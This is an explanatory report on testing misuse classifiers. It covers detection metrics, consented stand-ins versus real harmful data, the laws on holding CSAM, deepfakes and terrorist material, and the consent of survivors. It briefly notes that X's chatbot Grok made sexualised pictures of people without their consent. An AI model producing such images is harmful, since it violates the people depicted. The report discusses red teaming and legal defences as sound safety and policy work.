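# Consented stand-ins and real harmful data in test sets for misuse classifiers

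## What does a misuse classifier's test set have to show, and what can it be filled with?

A misuse classifier is a program that scores content or requests for a defined kind of abuse and flags whatever scores above a threshold. Social networks run them on posts and pictures, game companies on chats between players, and AI companies on users' prompts. The abuse may be a deepfake (a machine-made picture, voice or video of a real person), an adult grooming a child, hate speech, child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or a request for help with a weapon. Before anyone relies on a classifier, someone has to run it on a test set, a collection of items with known right answers, and count its mistakes.

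The harmful part of that collection is difficult to fill with real material, meaning content that people produced in actual abuse or misuse. Such material is often illegal to keep, and the people in it seldom agreed to its use in tests. Testers therefore turn to stand-ins, which are items that somebody made or donated to take the place of real material, such as a scene with actors or a paragraph from a language model. A stand-in counts as consented if the people who appear in it, or who wrote it, agreed both to its making and to its use in testing.

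### From a score to a decision

OpenAI offers developers a free moderation service that returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm. It advises them to treat the scores as signals, not as an automatic block, because an accurate score doesn't always indicate misuse. In OpenAI's own example, a single frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence, although nobody has misused anything. The developer decides whether to block the content, send it to a human or do nothing. Some services have no fixed threshold. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* describes a Google classifier that assigns images a review priority, so the effective threshold depends on how far down the queue the reviewers get.

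A misuse classifier's recall is the share of harmful items that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and it depends on prevalence, the share of harmful items among all the items classified. AUC ("area under the curve") doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

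A classifier can have a perfect AUC and still miss harmful messages. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and similar harms, on 2,332 machine-written cases, and counted a message as flagged when the service recommended some action on it. On English messages about gambling harm, the AUC was 1.000, so some threshold would have separated harmful from harmless messages without a mistake. The service still recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful ones.

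The meaning of a score also depends on prevalence, the share of items that are harmful. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model* describes the scores as calibrated, which means that an item scored 0.9 should have a 90% chance of being a violation. That can hold only for a particular mix of items. If the scores were calibrated on a mix in which half the items were harmful, an item scored 0.9 in a stream where one item in a thousand is harmful would have just under a 1% chance of being a violation.

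### A million items

Take a service that handles a million messages, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. On its test set the classifier had a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. If those figures hold in use, it catches 900 harmful messages and misses 100. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, which makes 9,990 false alarms. Precision is 900 out of 10,890, about 8%, so a moderator opens eleven harmless messages for every harmful one. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a benchmark of phishing websites, gives the general relation:

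precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) did nearly the same calculation for fraudulent video calls. With the defence unchanged, precision was 47.6% at a prevalence of 1%, 8.3% at 0.1% and 0.9% at 0.01%, while AUC did not change. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its original value raised precision at 0.1% prevalence to 47.4%.

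A prevalence of 0.1% is realistic for a large platform. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts prevalence on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026 at 0.07–0.08% for adult nudity and 0.20–0.21% for violent and graphic content, though Meta measures how often people see such content, which is not quite the same as its share of items. The same report gives a precision of about 91% for enforcement on Facebook as a whole. At 0.1% prevalence, a single classifier with 90% recall would need a false positive rate of about one in 11,000 to match that precision.

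Now suppose that the harmful items in the test were stand-ins, and that recall on real abuse is 60%. The classifier misses 400 harmful messages, four times as many as the test led the tester to expect. The extra misses are also hard to notice in daily operation. The number of flags falls by less than 3%, to 10,590, and precision drops from about 8% to about 6%. A reviewer who randomly sampled the 989,410 messages that the classifier let through would read roughly 2,500 for each harmful one found.

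The problem with stand-ins mostly concerns recall, because false positives are much easier to check. A service has plenty of harmless traffic, and when harm is this rare, nearly every flag is a false alarm, so the share of messages flagged (1.09% in the first case) is a fair estimate of the false positive rate. Tuzhykov recommends that platforms measure it on their own traffic. Small test sets give poor estimates of this rate. In three of the six *SITO* categories, the service flagged none of the harmless English messages, but with little more than a hundred of them per category, the true rate could still be as high as 3.2%, and the cautious estimate of precision at 1% prevalence was only about 20%. To show with the usual 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 harmless items without a single false flag. These should be ordinary items because, as Ho and colleagues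 point out, deliberately tricky harmless cases can draw more false alarms than typical traffic does.

All of these numbers also depend on the definition of harm. The German interior ministry, federal criminal police and commissioner against child sexual abuse reported that police received 205,728 tips in 2024 from NCMEC, the American clearing house for suspected child abuse online, and that 106,353 of them were relevant under German criminal law (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). That 52% is at best a rough proxy for precision, since the tips may not all come from classifiers, and a tip that falls outside German law may still describe something that broke a platform's rules. Measured prevalence also changes with labelling. Social Media Today quotes Meta as attributing an earlier rise in several categories largely to changes in how it trains reviewers, which altered the labels on its samples.

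### What can go into the harmful half, and the harmless one

The table lists the usual materials. Its legal column is only a general summary, because the rules differ by country and type of content.

| Material | Who consented | Lawful to hold? | How it differs from actual abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted scenes | The actors | Usually, unless the scene sexualises a child | Researchers choose script, light and camera; nobody is in danger |
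| Role-played chats | The volunteers on both sides | Usually | The writers know that it is a game, and a session is short |
| Decoy chats, where an adult poses as a child to a real offender | The decoy; not the offender | Often, within privacy law and the needs of a prosecution | The offender is real, the child is not, and the decoy may steer towards evidence |
| Donated harmless photos | Adult donors, for pictures of themselves | Yes, on the donors' terms | They contain no abuse and fill only the harmless side |
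| Lawful proxies, such as adult pornography | Sometimes the people shown, rarely for this use | Usually, if nothing illegal hides in the collection | A neighbouring kind of content |
| Synthetic items, which a machine generates | Nobody, or whoever lent a face or a text | Text usually; sexual images of children not, in many countries | They carry the generator's habits; no offender is trying to get past the classifier |
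| Scraped posts | Nobody | Depends on content, privacy law and the site's terms | Real, but only what was public and what moderators had left up |
| User reports | At most the person who reports | For the service, within limits | Real, but tilted towards what people notice and object to |
| Service logs | Users accepted general terms, seldom more | For the service, for limited purposes and periods | Closest to the classifier's daily work, but mostly without labels |
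| Seized material | Nobody | For custodians only where the content is illegal (a police force, an authorised hotline) | Actual abuse, from the cases that investigators found |

Test sets for misuse classifiers involve a trade-off between realism and control, which Ho and colleagues describe for deepfake fraud. Reported incidents are realistic, but they are few and lack full transcripts. Role-play by trained operators yields complete transcripts, though participants who know about the exercise may behave differently. Generated scenarios can be produced in any number, but they inherit the biases of the model that wrote them. Ho and colleagues recommend using all three and publishing the mix.

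There is far less choice of test material for CSAM. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues note in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* that most organisations have no access to the material, that generating it for a test is illegal, and that no public benchmark exists. Some researchers collect lawful images instead. Monash University's *Crowdsourcing to combat child abuse* describes an appeal to adults for photographs of their own childhoods, which give a classifier examples of children in safe situations. Donors may withdraw their pictures later, according to the Australian Federal Police's *AFP launches call to action to help combat child sexual abuse*. Other researchers test a part of the task that needs only lawful images. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025) tests only whether detectors can tell that a child is present in an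 ordinary image. It contains 10,000 image-caption pairs, and the best of three detectors found 75.3% of the children. Collections thought to be lawful can also contain abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection reports in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* that it found some in NudeNet, a collection that researchers use to build nudity detectors.

### Consented, staged and synthetic

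"Consented," "staged" and "synthetic" mean different things, though people often use them together as the opposite of "real." Consent is about what the people involved agreed to, and staging is about whether any abuse took place. Whether an item is synthetic depends only on whether a machine generated it.

An actor's scene is consented and staged, but not synthetic. A woman who donates threats she received provides real material with her own consent, but not the sender's. In a decoy chat, one person is playing a role and the other is in earnest. A deepfake that classmates passed around to humiliate a girl is both synthetic and real material, because the abuse consisted of making and sharing it.

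Testers are most likely to overlook a lack of consent when the data is synthetic. A generated image may still harm a real person, because the face in it may be theirs. Free tools can produce a realistic deepfake of a particular child in 15 minutes from as few as 20 pictures, according to research by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, reported in Marie Claire UK. Blackmailers have made such deepfakes from scraped photographs, and Britain's National Crime Agency has advised schools to take identifiable pupils off their websites. Synthetic text raises a milder version of the problem. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) used language models to rewrite 200 harmful posts from the forum 4chan, and nobody asked the original writers for consent.

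### Three things a test can be for

The most demanding use of a test is to estimate how a classifier will do in deployment, as the 90% in the example was meant to do. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives sufficient conditions for this inference: the test data are independent of the model, they are a random sample from the population the model will be used on, and there are enough of them. Stand-ins fail the second condition because they aren't drawn from that population. The estimate might still be right, but someone would have to show that recall on the stand-ins matches recall on real material, which requires some real material. Real material can fail the second condition too. Seized images, for example, are a sample of what the police found, which may look quite different from what people are uploading now.

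There is some reason to expect machine-made items to make a classifier look better than it is. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) found that generated reading-comprehension questions were often valid but easier than human-written ones. In *SITO*, the service caught 93.6% of harmful cases from one model family, 89.5% from the second, and 67.9% from a third that had contributed only a small control set. The last figure rests on 28 cases, so it suggests a possible problem but is too imprecise to show how large it is.

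A test set can rank classifiers correctly even if it doesn't measure their absolute performance accurately. If every candidate's score drops by about the same amount on real material, the order stays the same and a buyer still picks the right one. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how researchers rebuilt ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, from scratch. Models scored 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their order held. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in search engines. Machine-made test queries inflated absolute scores more than they disturbed comparisons, except that they favoured systems built on the same language model that wrote the test. The choice of generator also matters. In *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025), the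 rank correlation with a human-written test was 0.92 for questions from one model and 0.74 for questions from another. None of these studies tested misuse classifiers, whose scores could easily drop by unequal amounts. If one classifier falls from 90% on stand-ins to 60% on real material and another falls from 85% to 75%, the stand-in test ranks the worse one first.

The ranking also depends on the measure. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for programs that catch invented citations, argues that tools rank in the same order at any prevalence. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports that at 1% prevalence a single detector of AI-generated images reached a precision of 57% and an ensemble of detectors only 13%, although the main results had suggested that the ensemble was better. Both papers can be right, because at any fixed prevalence precision rises with the ratio of recall to false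 positive rate, so ranking by precision gives the same order at every prevalence. Ranking by AUC or by accuracy on a balanced test set can give a different order.

A test set meant to find specific weaknesses doesn't need to resemble real content as closely as other test sets do. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) has 3,728 short test sentences, written by hand and from templates, each aimed at one suspected fault in hate speech detectors. Google's Perspective, with a score cutoff of 50%, classified 89.5% of the hateful sentences correctly, but only 3.8% of the harmless sentences that deny a hateful claim, such as "No Muslim deserves to die". The test sentences have to be things that people might plausibly write, and their labels have to be correct, so five annotators checked each one. They don't have to be a representative sample of the internet. *Beyond Static Benchmarks*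 (2026) maps what four detectors miss, using comments that a language model wrote in the voice of invented personas. It applies a similar check to these comments, and the annotators' majority verdict was right for 96 of 100.

However, failing such a test is more informative than passing it. If a classifier fails on a plausible stand-in, it has a weakness, even if the rest of the set is artificial. Röttger and colleagues caution that a pass shows only the absence of that particular weakness, and they offer *HateCheck* as a complement to test sets of real-world hate speech.

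## What does the law allow a tester to hold?

A tester can break the law by making an item, keeping it or passing it on. Building a test set involves making or copying items and keeping them, and others can repeat the test only if the tester shares them. Which of these acts are crimes depends on the content and the country, and a good purpose is a defence only where the law makes it one. The table leaves out the exceptions for police and prosecutors.

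| Content and place | Keeping | Making | Sharing | Is testing a defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAM of real children, US | Offence | Offence | Offence | No |
| Machine-made CSAM, US | Offence if obscene, except at home in three states | Offence if obscene | Offence if obscene | No |
| Photographic or photorealistic CSAM, UK | Offence | Offence | Offence | Perhaps, as a legitimate reason or as crime prevention; ministers can add a defence for testing image generators |
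| Realistic CSAM, Germany | Offence | Offence | Offence | Only within official or professional duties |
| Instructions useful to terrorists, UK | Offence | Offence | Offence with intent or recklessness | Yes for academic research, unclear for companies |
| Intimate images of adults without their consent, UK | Usually lawful | Offence for deepfakes | Offence | At most as a reasonable excuse |

### CSAM in the United States

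Knowingly possessing CSAM is a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, or twenty if the images show a child under 12. There is no exemption for research. The closest provision protects someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, so it wouldn't cover a tester who needs to keep hundreds. According to *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025), NCMEC is the only group that the federal government authorises to handle the material. Even Thorn, a charity that builds tools against child sexual abuse, relies on partners who are allowed to store and review CSAM, so when one of its models performs worse than expected, its engineers have to wait for those partners to report back.

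Platforms are in a different position because they receive the material from users whether they want it or not. A platform that learns of apparent CSAM must report it to NCMEC, but has no duty to search for it. Under the REPORT Act of May 2024, it must preserve the reported content for a year, up from 90 days. Mithani says this change was meant to help police, who kept running out of time. The Act also lets a platform keep the content longer to reduce the spread of online child sexual exploitation or to prevent it. A platform could argue that testing its own classifier on preserved reports serves that purpose, though the statute doesn't mention testing. The provision also doesn't help a university or small vendor that has no reports of its own.

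Arkansas's law on possessing CSAM has an exception for adversarial testing. Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means attacking a system as a malicious user would, such as by trying to get an image generator to produce abuse images. A state can't grant exemptions from federal law, so a tester who relied on the Arkansas exception could still face a federal charge.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour for red teaming. She argues that offenders can try anything against a model, while the people responsible for securing it have to stop before they risk creating an illegal image. Testers can lawfully check whether a model can draw a child and, separately, a nude adult. Thorn suggests presuming that a model which can do both can combine them, though the test isn't conclusive. Removing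 either kind of image from the training data may not make a model safe. In preliminary results from Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University and colleagues, a model could still draw a child wearing glasses after they had filtered out about 94% of the images of children.

Two options would be quicker than legislation. The Department of Justice could publish a letter promising not to prosecute, much as it excluded good-faith security research from computer-fraud charges in 2022, or the president could issue an executive order. A later change of policy could undo either one, and private agreements between the department and individual companies wouldn't scale. The main objection to any safe harbour is that offenders could pose as safety staff. Pfefferkorn would limit immunity to a company's employees and contractors, which would exclude lone impostors but also independent researchers.

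Her proposal is about generators, so it would only partly help someone testing a classifier. Red teaming an image service also tests any filter the service uses to catch abusive output. But such a safe harbour wouldn't obviously let anyone keep the output as a test set for other classifiers, and it wouldn't cover photographs of real abuse.

Congress recently changed the rules on who may store CSAM, but for cloud companies rather than testers. The president signed H.R. 7834, the Safe Cloud Storage Act, on 2 December 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bills H.R. 2302, H.R. 2400, H.R. 5254, H.R. 7834* (2026). The Senate had passed a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Safe Cloud Storage Act*, on 20 May. The House Judiciary Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7834* (2026), the version the committee considered in July, limits the liability of cloud companies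 that store CSAM under contract for police and prosecutors. A company may open the files only with the consent of the agency it works for, and only for maintenance, technical assistance or running forensic tools. It loses its protection if it acts for an unrelated purpose. The agency may pass material to others as an investigation or prosecution requires, so a police force could probably have its vendor run a classifier over evidence in a case. Neither the Senate's text nor the committee's provides for a developer who wants to measure how much abuse the classifier misses.

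### CSAM in the United Kingdom

British law is less absolute about possession. Under the Criminal Justice Act 1988, a person charged with possessing an indecent photograph of a child can plead a "legitimate reason" for having it. In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), the High Court accepted that research could be such a reason, though it expected courts to be sceptical and to ask whether a genuine researcher had any alternative. But English courts also treat downloading or copying an image as "making" it, a separate and more serious offence to which a legitimate reason is no defence. The tester would instead have to prove that making the copy was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime. Testing a detector arguably qualifies, but few companies would want to risk prosecution to settle the question.

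Parliament has now given ministers the power to create a clearer defence. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations that protect "persons who are authorised" to carry out technology testing. Section 112 lists the offences these regulations may cover, including making or possessing indecent photographs of children, possessing extreme pornography, and sharing or creating intimate images. When the UK government announced the power in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), it expected to authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF).

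The definition of testing is narrow. It covers activities "in the course of, or in connection with" testing technology for either of two purposes: to investigate whether somebody made or adapted it for creating prohibited material, or to find out whether it can be used to create such material or help to create it. A detector doesn't create anything. Whether the defence could still reach the tester of a classifier seems to depend on where the classifier sits:

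- If it is the output filter of an image generator, the test of the whole product is also a test of the filter. This appears to be within the definition. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) gives as a reason for the power that developers can't at present tell when safeguards fail or verify that their interventions work.
- If a tester saves the generator's illegal output to try out a social network's detector later, the purpose has changed. "In connection with" might stretch to a classifier that sorts the output during the generator test, but hardly to a permanent test set for a different product.
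- If the tester wants to hold photographs of real abuse to measure a detector's recall, section 111 doesn't help. The tester is back with the older defences.

The section, which came into force on 29 June 2026, also protects nobody by itself, because it only creates a power to make regulations. Both Houses of Parliament have to approve the regulations, and a minister then has to authorise the particular tester, possibly with conditions, fees and fines for breaches. The UK government argued for leaving the details to regulations because the technology and the list of suitable testers will both change. That is a fair reason, but a company can't plan a test based on the Act alone.

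Demand for detectors is growing. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that on 16 November 2026 the regulator Ofcom finalised rules requiring large platforms to look for CSAM in publicly shared content, including previously unseen images. The rules take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Platforms can find known images by hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list, and the IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* reports that the new rules extend hash matching to more sites. Previously unseen images have no fingerprint on any list, so platforms need a classifier to find them. Ofcom expressed "a high degree of confidence" only in detection tools for CSAM images, and it dropped a plan to require automatic detection of fraud.

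The platforms will therefore have to rely on classifiers that most of them can't lawfully test on the material in question, or can test only at some legal risk. Ofcom's position is easier. It has a separate power to order a company to use accredited software, and Martin reports that the government's accuracy standards for accreditation came into force in September, although Ofcom hasn't announced any accredited tool. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates a new offence of possessing an abuse-image generator, with a defence for anyone who assists Ofcom with its online safety work. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says this defence follows the existing law on indecent photographs. A laboratory that tested tools for Ofcom would thus seem to face much less legal risk than one that ran the same test for a platform.

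### Can a stand-in itself be illegal?

If testers can't use real images, the obvious alternative is to generate some. In the US, whether that is legal depends on a line of free speech cases. The Supreme Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that the government can't punish a person merely for having obscene material at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it declined to extend this to photographs of real children, because producing them harms the child and a market for them encourages more abuse. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it struck down a federal ban on images that merely "appear to be" of minors, because no child had suffered in the making of such images and the ban also covered material that wasn't obscene, a legal category for sexual content that is patently offensive and has no serious value.

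Congress responded in 2003 with section 1466A of the federal criminal code, which is mostly limited to obscene images but doesn't require a real child or even a realistic picture. In their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Hall and Carpenter ask the Supreme Court to review a man's conviction over a hand-drawn cartoon on his computer. They quote the statute as covering "a visual depiction of any kind, including a drawing". A realistic image of an identifiable child falls under the ordinary CSAM laws instead, even if it is machine-made and not obscene.

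Some readers may take *United States v. Anderegg*, which the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit decided on 25 August 2026, as permission to hold synthetic CSAM. Steven Anderegg had made thousands of images with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and prosecutors accused him of sending some to a minor. According to LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the court upheld the dismissal of one charge, possession under section 1466A, because *Stanley* and *Ashcroft* protect the possession of obscene virtual images at home. Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026) reports that a concurring judge agreed that precedent required this outcome, but said the courts would benefit from new Supreme Court guidance now that the technology has changed.

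The ruling gives a tester very little protection. It binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and it concerns possession at home, not on a company server or in a university laboratory. Section 1466A separately prohibits producing and receiving the images, and a tester would have to do one or the other to get them. PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* also notes that the protection is for images that don't depict a particular child. That is hard to guarantee because, as Mithani reports, many of the open models that offenders use had photographs of real abuse in their training data.

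British law has no such exception. Gullon-Scott (2026) argues in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* that the UK has no equivalent of the constitutional rules on which *Anderegg* rests. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers both photographs and "pseudo-photographs", which are images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. Making, possessing or distributing a photorealistic synthetic child abuse image is therefore a crime, just as it is for a real one. Drawings and other images that nobody would mistake for photographs can still be illegal to possess as "prohibited images" under a 2009 statute.

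A stand-in made by consenting adults can still be illegal. Section 107 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which had no starting date when the Act passed, makes it an offence to possess a realistic pornographic image in which a performer is pretending to be under 16. Whether a performer is pretending depends on what a reasonable person would think from the image and any accompanying sound or information, and a merely fanciful pretence doesn't count. The performers have a separate defence if both were at least 16 and nobody was harmed without consent. A tester who holds the film would need to show a legitimate reason, although no prosecution can start without the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions.

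Collections of ordinary adult pornography, which researchers use as a lawful substitute, carry a similar but smaller risk in the UK. They may contain extreme pornography or scenes of strangulation, and section 112 lists both as offences. The same Act would add pornography that shows sex between relatives, but this change also has no starting date.

Text is safer to hold, but the law restricts some of it too. It is a crime in the UK to possess a "paedophile manual", which is any item with advice or guidance on sexually abusing children. The 2026 Act extends this to advice on creating synthetic abuse images. The IWF found a guide of that kind in 2023, according to the UK government. An invented grooming conversation between two volunteers would rarely count as advice, but an AI model's detailed answers to an offender's questions might well. A company that tests a filter for such answers needs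 examples of them.

### Germany and the European Union

Germany treats realistic images much as the UK does. For *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026), two prosecutors and two legal scholars independently analysed a series of scenarios and then settled their differences. They concluded that anyone who deliberately generates realistic CSAM commits the main offence, but that artistic or cartoon-like images are no offence if the person does not intend to disseminate them. A German tester may therefore keep drawings but not publish them as a benchmark, and results on drawings are weak evidence of how well a classifier works on photographs.

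The same analysis extends to people who never generate an image themselves. A researcher who releases a model can be liable for aiding the user's offence if the researcher knew of the risk and accepted it. Up-to-date safeguards make that hard to prove, but a clause in the terms of use that forbids CSAM may make it easier to prove, because it is evidence that the researcher foresaw the problem. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues recommend red teaming as one of the safeguards, but a developer who does this would be trying to make the model produce images that it is a crime to make.

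Section 184b(5) of the German criminal code exempts possession that serves exclusively to carry out a state task, a task agreed with a competent authority, or an official or professional duty. A university that works for a prosecutor's office under a written agreement can plausibly use this exemption. A company that tests its product on its own initiative has a weaker claim, since a business interest is not obviously a professional duty. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues explain that a platform provider isn't liable for illegal content that users have stored until it actually knows of it, and then it must act without delay. A provider may therefore lawfully hold an unexamined log, but labelling it for a test set creates the knowledge that ends the protection.

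An EU directive of 2011 underlies the German rules. It requires every member state to criminalise the possession of CSAM, which it defines to include realistic images. The offences apply to conduct "without right", and according to the preamble, this wording allows member states to provide a defence for a medical or scientific purpose, for example. EU law would therefore permit a research exemption for classifier tests, but each country decides whether to provide one, so a team in several countries needs a defence in each.

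A 2021 EU regulation temporarily let messaging services voluntarily scan private messages for CSAM, despite the general rules on the confidentiality of communications. It has lapsed, and the IWF is campaigning to restore it. Without it, a service has much less legal room to run a classifier over its European users' messages, let alone to collect the results as test data.

### Terrorist instructions

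Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism, or to view it online. The maximum sentence is 15 years. The information has to be of practical use, so a bomb-making guide counts and a propaganda film usually doesn't. A test set for an extremism classifier on a social network may therefore be mostly lawful to hold.

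For AI models, the risk depends on whether the classifier checks prompts or outputs. A company testing a prompt filter needs only users' questions, and a question about building a bomb normally contains nothing that would help a terrorist. To test an output filter, the company needs answers dangerous enough to be worth blocking, such as bomb-making instructions that would help a terrorist.

Unlike the laws on CSAM, section 58 expressly provides for research. A person with a reasonable excuse commits no offence, and since 2019 the statute has specified that academic research and journalism count. Once the defendant produces some evidence of an excuse, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. A company's safety team isn't doing academic research in the usual sense, so it would have to rely on the general wording about a reasonable excuse. Its excuse seems good, but the House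 of Lords ruled in 2009 that an excuse must be objectively reasonable, which leaves the decision to a jury. The new power to protect technology testers doesn't resolve this, because section 112 contains no terrorism offence.

Sharing a test set is a separate legal question from holding one. Under the Terrorism Act 2006, passing on a terrorist publication is a crime if the sharer intends to encourage or assist terrorism or is reckless about doing so. Sending an encrypted set to a known laboratory is unlikely to be a crime under this rule, but posting it on a public website could be. The EU's regulation on removing terrorist content online excludes material shared publicly for research, but it governs removal by platforms and doesn't protect anyone from prosecution under national criminal law.

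### Intimate images of adults

For intimate images of adults, the offences in section 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* are sharing an intimate photograph or film, creating a fake one, and requesting such a fake, but not possession alone. A researcher in England who saved sexual deepfakes of adults from a public forum would therefore usually not commit one of these offences. Making new deepfakes of real people for the test without their consent would be an offence unless the researcher had a reasonable excuse, and giving the collection to another team might also be an offence.

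In the US, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images online without consent, including realistic fakes. It exempts good-faith disclosures for a legitimate scientific purpose, which makes it more permissive towards researchers than any federal law on CSAM. An openly downloadable benchmark would still be hard to defend as a good-faith disclosure, because a controlled archive that takes requests would serve the same purpose. The Act also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, so a test set that stores links instead of files will shrink as victims report images.

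The main danger with any scraped set is that it may include minors. If one picture shows a 17-year-old, possessing that file falls under CSAM laws in all the countries discussed here, and the original uploader's statement that everyone was over 18 offers little assurance.

### Scraped posts and personal data

Hateful or bullying posts are usually lawful to possess, but in Europe the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the processing of any personal data they contain, even if the data are public. Article 9 prohibits processing special categories of data, such as those that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Hate speech often contains such data. For example, a post that abuses a named man for being gay contains data about his sexual orientation and may also reveal its writer's political opinions.

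One exception is for data that a person has "manifestly made public". It can cover what the author chose to reveal about himself, but not what he wrote about a victim who published nothing. A tester will more often need the exception for scientific research. That exception must have a basis in EU or national law, and the researcher must apply safeguards under Article 89, such as collecting no more data than necessary and replacing names with codes where the research allows it. Replacing names is harmless in many tests, but a classifier for targeted harassment may depend on them, so the change can make the data easier or harder to classify.

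The GDPR allows researchers to reuse data collected for another purpose, and they needn't inform every person individually if that would take disproportionate effort. A company's testing can count as scientific research if it follows recognised methods, but a routine quality check before a product launch probably doesn't. For such a check, the company might have a legitimate interest in processing ordinary personal data but no exception that allows it to process the special categories.

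The GDPR determines whether researchers may use data, but it doesn't require platforms to share any. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers access to non-public data once a national regulator has approved them. The detailed rules for this have applied since 29 October 2025. The research must contribute to understanding systemic risks, which include the spread of illegal content, or to assessing what the platform does about them. A study of how much hate speech a platform's classifier misses fits that description well. A separate provision gives qualifying researchers access to data already public on the platform.

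Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, so a vendor can't use Article 40 to test its own product. They must also disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or create a security risk. Approval doesn't suspend the criminal law, so a researcher with permission to study illegal content on a platform still needs a defence under national law before copying any CSAM in it.

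## Whose consent is needed, and what does it settle?

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) studies sexualised pictures that X's chatbot Grok made of people without their consent. The researchers first asked X for data under Article 40. X declined in late 2025, so they collected the material themselves. Their institution's ethics board approved the work, and they argue that the public benefit of studying such abuse outweighs the limited harm of collecting the material. But neither X nor the board could consent on behalf of the people in the pictures, who have the most to lose.

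Other people have a stake in a test set too, including those who label it. The table shows what each of them could agree to. None of these agreements replaces a legal defence. For instance, a survivor's permission doesn't make it lawful for a tester to hold an abuse image.

| Person | What they could agree to | Can a tester get it? | Can they take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim in abuse material | Use of particular images for a stated purpose | Sometimes, if police know who the victim is and the victim is now an adult | From a custodian's collection, yes; from copies in circulation, no |
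| Person named or shown in a scraped post | Keeping and labelling the post | Rarely, since the tester may not know who they are | Only if they learn of the test set and the tester can find the item |
| Offender who wrote messages | Use of his words | Possibly, but few testers would ask | Hardly ever |
| Actor or role-player | The scene or chat, and later uses of it | Yes | Depends on the contract and on who has copies |
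| Donor of photos | Use of pictures of themselves | Yes, from adults | Yes, while one institution holds the only copy |
| Annotator, who labels the items | Exposure to a described kind of content | Yes, though they may need the job | They can stop, but can't unsee anything |

Few people would give an offender a veto over the use of his messages, and a tester who asked for permission would end up with chats from offenders who don't mind scrutiny. But unless the "child" was a decoy, a child wrote much of a grooming log, and the child's claim to privacy remains even if the offender's is dismissed. Ballin, Humphries and colleagues (2025), in *Survivor Perspectives on Institutional Use of Child Sexual Abuse Material*, count such logs as abuse material in their own right and note that universities and companies use them to develop detectors.

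### Images of abuse

Survivors have rarely had a say in how institutions use images of their abuse. Ballin and colleagues reviewed the literature on what police, courts, companies and universities do with seized material, and found very little about the views of the people shown. Researchers rarely studied survivors of recorded abuse as a distinct group until a 2017 survey of 150 of them.

Monash University's *Handle with care* (2025) describes a study that asked survivors more directly. The researchers interviewed 13 survivors and 11 professionals from policing, justice and policy, and received 87 anonymous survey responses. In a joint statement, participants said that for many of them even lawful use of the material "can feel like a continuation of the original harm". The statement is good evidence that some survivors feel this way, but it doesn't reliably show how common the feeling is,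 because people who volunteer for such a study may feel more strongly than those who don't.

Part of the harm is the fear of being seen. Ballin and colleagues quote a woman known as Amy, who wrote in a victim impact statement that she lived in constant fear of someone seeing her pictures and recognising her. A careful test can largely meet this objection, because a program can score images on a police computer without anyone looking at them. Most uses by people outside the police already work like this. But Amy also wrote "I want it all erased", and a test doesn't give her that even if nobody sees the images. The tester can only reply that police usually keep the images as evidence anyway, so the test puts them to a new use without creating another copy.

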